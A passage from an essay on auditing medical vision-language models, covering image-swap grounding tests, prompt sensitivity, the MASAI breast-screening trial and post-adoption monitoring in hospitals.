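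**Comparison with radiologists.** On the balanced set of 200 scans, the two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the best system scored 73%. That is 9 points below the lower-scoring radiologist, but even a 9-point margin would not make the system equivalent, because its whole confidence interval has to fall within the margin. This gate looks like the safest of the four, but it could reject a model that finds what radiologists miss. If the questions are badly chosen, it could also admit a model that ignores the image. *MIRAGE*'s text-only model, for example, beat radiologists.

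A better accuracy gate than the one in the table would require a balanced accuracy of at least 55% on the questions that need the image. It would admit the same four systems as the swap gate. This is expected, because SSP combines the same two rates as balanced accuracy, measured on replacement scans. On a well-balanced set of yes-or-no questions, a careful accuracy test therefore achieves much of what the audit does.

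The audit has a clearer advantage when the text contains real information about the patient. A model can reach a high balanced accuracy from symptoms and earlier reports, and balancing the answers doesn't remove those clues. Changing only the scan shows whether the answer depends on the image or the text.

### What an audit can add

A failed swap test is difficult for a company to explain away. It could object that the labels are wrong or the replacement scans are poor, but repeating the test with a second set of scans would settle either objection fairly quickly.

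The test uses only a model's answers, so a hospital would need only the company's permission to run it on a closed commercial product. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that their audit takes a few thousand extra queries per system, which would cost far less than a clinical trial.

A hospital could detect image use with far fewer. Suppose a model resembles Qwen3-VL-32B, with a UAR of 74% and an OFR of 48%, so its SSP is 22 points. If the results of the two swaps are independent, 100 correct answers would give a 95% interval of about 13 points either way:

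1.96 × √((0.74 × 0.26 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ 100) = 0.13

The interval would run from 9 to 35 points, which excludes zero. A model that passes overall can still answer questions about atelectasis without using the image, so the hospital would need about 100 correct answers for each finding to be similarly confident about all of them.

### Why passing should not be enough

An audit describes one version of a model with one prompt. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 100 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. MedGemma-4B classified 56 scans correctly when the options were "A) Pneumonia" and "B) No pneumonia", and 75 when the options were reversed.

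The F1 scores in the paper, which combine missed cases and false alarms, make it possible to work out what changed. MedGemma raised no false alarms with either order, but it found 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases with the first and 25 with the second. If those rates held on replacement scans, its SSP would be 12 points with one order and 50 with the other:

12 + 100 − 100 = 12

50 + 100 − 100 = 50

So a company could quadruple a model's grounding score by swapping two options, without changing the model. An audit used to decide deployment has to test the model with the exact prompt and settings the hospital will use.

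Refusals create a similar problem. When McLaughlin and colleagues asked the general-purpose Gemma directly whether the image contained pneumonia, it refused to answer for 84 scans. It was right about 15 of the other 16, which is 94% accuracy if refusals are excluded. Lotfinia and colleagues' main rates also leave out non-answers, so any deployment gate based on them would need to limit how often a model may decline to answer.

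Updates would make an old audit unreliable too. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a company and the agency agree in advance on certain future changes to an AI device. The company has to explain how it will test the modified versions, so the plan would be a natural place to promise a new swap test after every update.

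Results on yes-or-no questions may not apply to report writing, the main clinical use of these models. The revised version suggests applying the same swaps to generated reports. A researcher could have the model write one report from the original scan and another from a scan with the opposite label, then use software to check whether each report mentions the finding. But radiology reports often leave out absent findings, so the software would need a rule for whether an omission counts as "No". Many reports also contain stock phrases such as "heart size is normal". A model could use the image for the main finding and fill in the rest with such phrases regardless of the scan, so the audit would need to check each statement separately.

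If the tool also receives the patient's history, a swapped scan may contradict it, for example by showing no pacemaker in a patient who has one. The best response might be to warn that the scan seems to belong to someone else, and an audit should count that as a success. Using an earlier scan of the same patient, from before the finding appeared, would avoid most of these contradictions.

Jiang and colleagues combine a model's capability, safety and grounding scores into one score by taking their harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down more than an ordinary average. For example, scores of 90, 60 and 30 have an average of 60 but a harmonic mean of 49. Their safety score weights failures by potential harm, counting those in the most dangerous category eight times as much as those in the least dangerous.

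This is better than a plain average, but a strength can still make up for a serious weakness. Separate minimum requirements seem safer. A hospital could reject any model that is sold for reading scans but gives answers that don't depend on the scan. Models that pass would still have to be tested for accuracy, harmful errors and effects on radiologists.

### What a clinical trial can settle

A prospective trial can measure the effect on patients directly. The best example in imaging is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a detection system called Transpara, which is not a vision-language model, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read most of these mammograms,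 and two read those with the highest risk.

*The Lancet* published the trial's main results in January 2026. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due.

| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

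The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI screening as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the upper end fell just inside the margin. The trial showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on this outcome, but not that it reduced interval cancers. An earlier analysis found that the AI group needed about 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

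Retrospective studies can suggest similar savings without showing what would happen in practice. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, which estimated that using AI to choose which scans need a second reading could cut radiologists' reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. But the radiologists had read those scans without the AI, and knowing its assessment could have made them more careful with some and less careful with others. MASAI included such effects because its radiologists used the AI while screening patients.

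A hospital that wants to run the same screening program with the same software can learn more from MASAI than from any grounding audit. The trial also provides indirect evidence that Transpara used the mammograms. If Transpara's risk scores had been random, the women whose mammograms were read by one radiologist instead of two would have been chosen at random, and screening would probably have found fewer cancers. The trial can't show whether the scores depended on the tumours themselves or on something that tends to accompany them.

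It would be riskier to skip the audit for a report-drafting tool that also receives text. Imagine a trial with two groups of 10,000 patients, where 200 patients in each group have a new finding that nothing in their history suggests. Radiologists working alone miss 20 of these findings. Radiologists who see drafts based only on the history miss 26, because a confident normal report makes them slightly less careful. A difference of six is far too small for this trial to detect reliably. Researchers could conclude that the drafts save time without increasing missed findings, although the drafts contain nothing from the scan. A swap test would reveal this, because the drafts would stay the same when the current scan changed.

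Trials are also slow. MASAI enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and its main results arrived more than three years later. A vision-language model tested on that schedule would be several generations old by the time the results appeared. Researchers can audit each new version to check that it still uses the scan, but passing the audit doesn't show that the trial's result applies to that version. It could use the image just as much and make more dangerous mistakes.

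### Checking a model after adoption

A hospital's patients and scanners may differ from those in any earlier study, so the hospital needs to keep checking a model after adopting it. The easiest method is to compare the model's drafts with the radiologists' final reports, but this makes the model look better than it is because the radiologists saw the drafts first. If a radiologist accepts a draft that misses a small pneumothorax, the comparison counts the miss as correct.

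The hospital could avoid this by having radiologists read a random sample of scans without the drafts. Suppose it takes 2,000 chest X-rays a month and sets aside 5%, or 100. If 10% of patients have a pleural effusion, the sample contains about 10 cases a month. A model that finds 8 of them has a measured sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. After a year, with about 120 cases, the interval around 80% would narrow to about 7 points either way. This monitoring can detect a moderate decline within a year, but it will probably miss one that lasts a few weeks.

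A swap test on stored local scans is a faster way to check for one particular failure, a model not using the image. After the model is updated or the hospital installs a new scanner, staff could run the test on a few hundred scans whose findings radiologists have already confirmed without AI. They should regularly replace some of the stored scans so that developers can't tune the model to a fixed set.

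The swap test can also help explain a sudden change in the model's answers. If the share of "Yes" answers about pneumonia doubles in January, the cause could be a flu outbreak or a software fault. An outbreak wouldn't change the mix of scans in the swap test, because every question has one replacement scan with pneumonia and one without. If SSP stays the same, an outbreak becomes the more likely explanation, although the model could still have become worse at something the stored scans don't include. If SSP falls towards zero, the hospital should stop using the model's pneumonia answers until it finds the cause.
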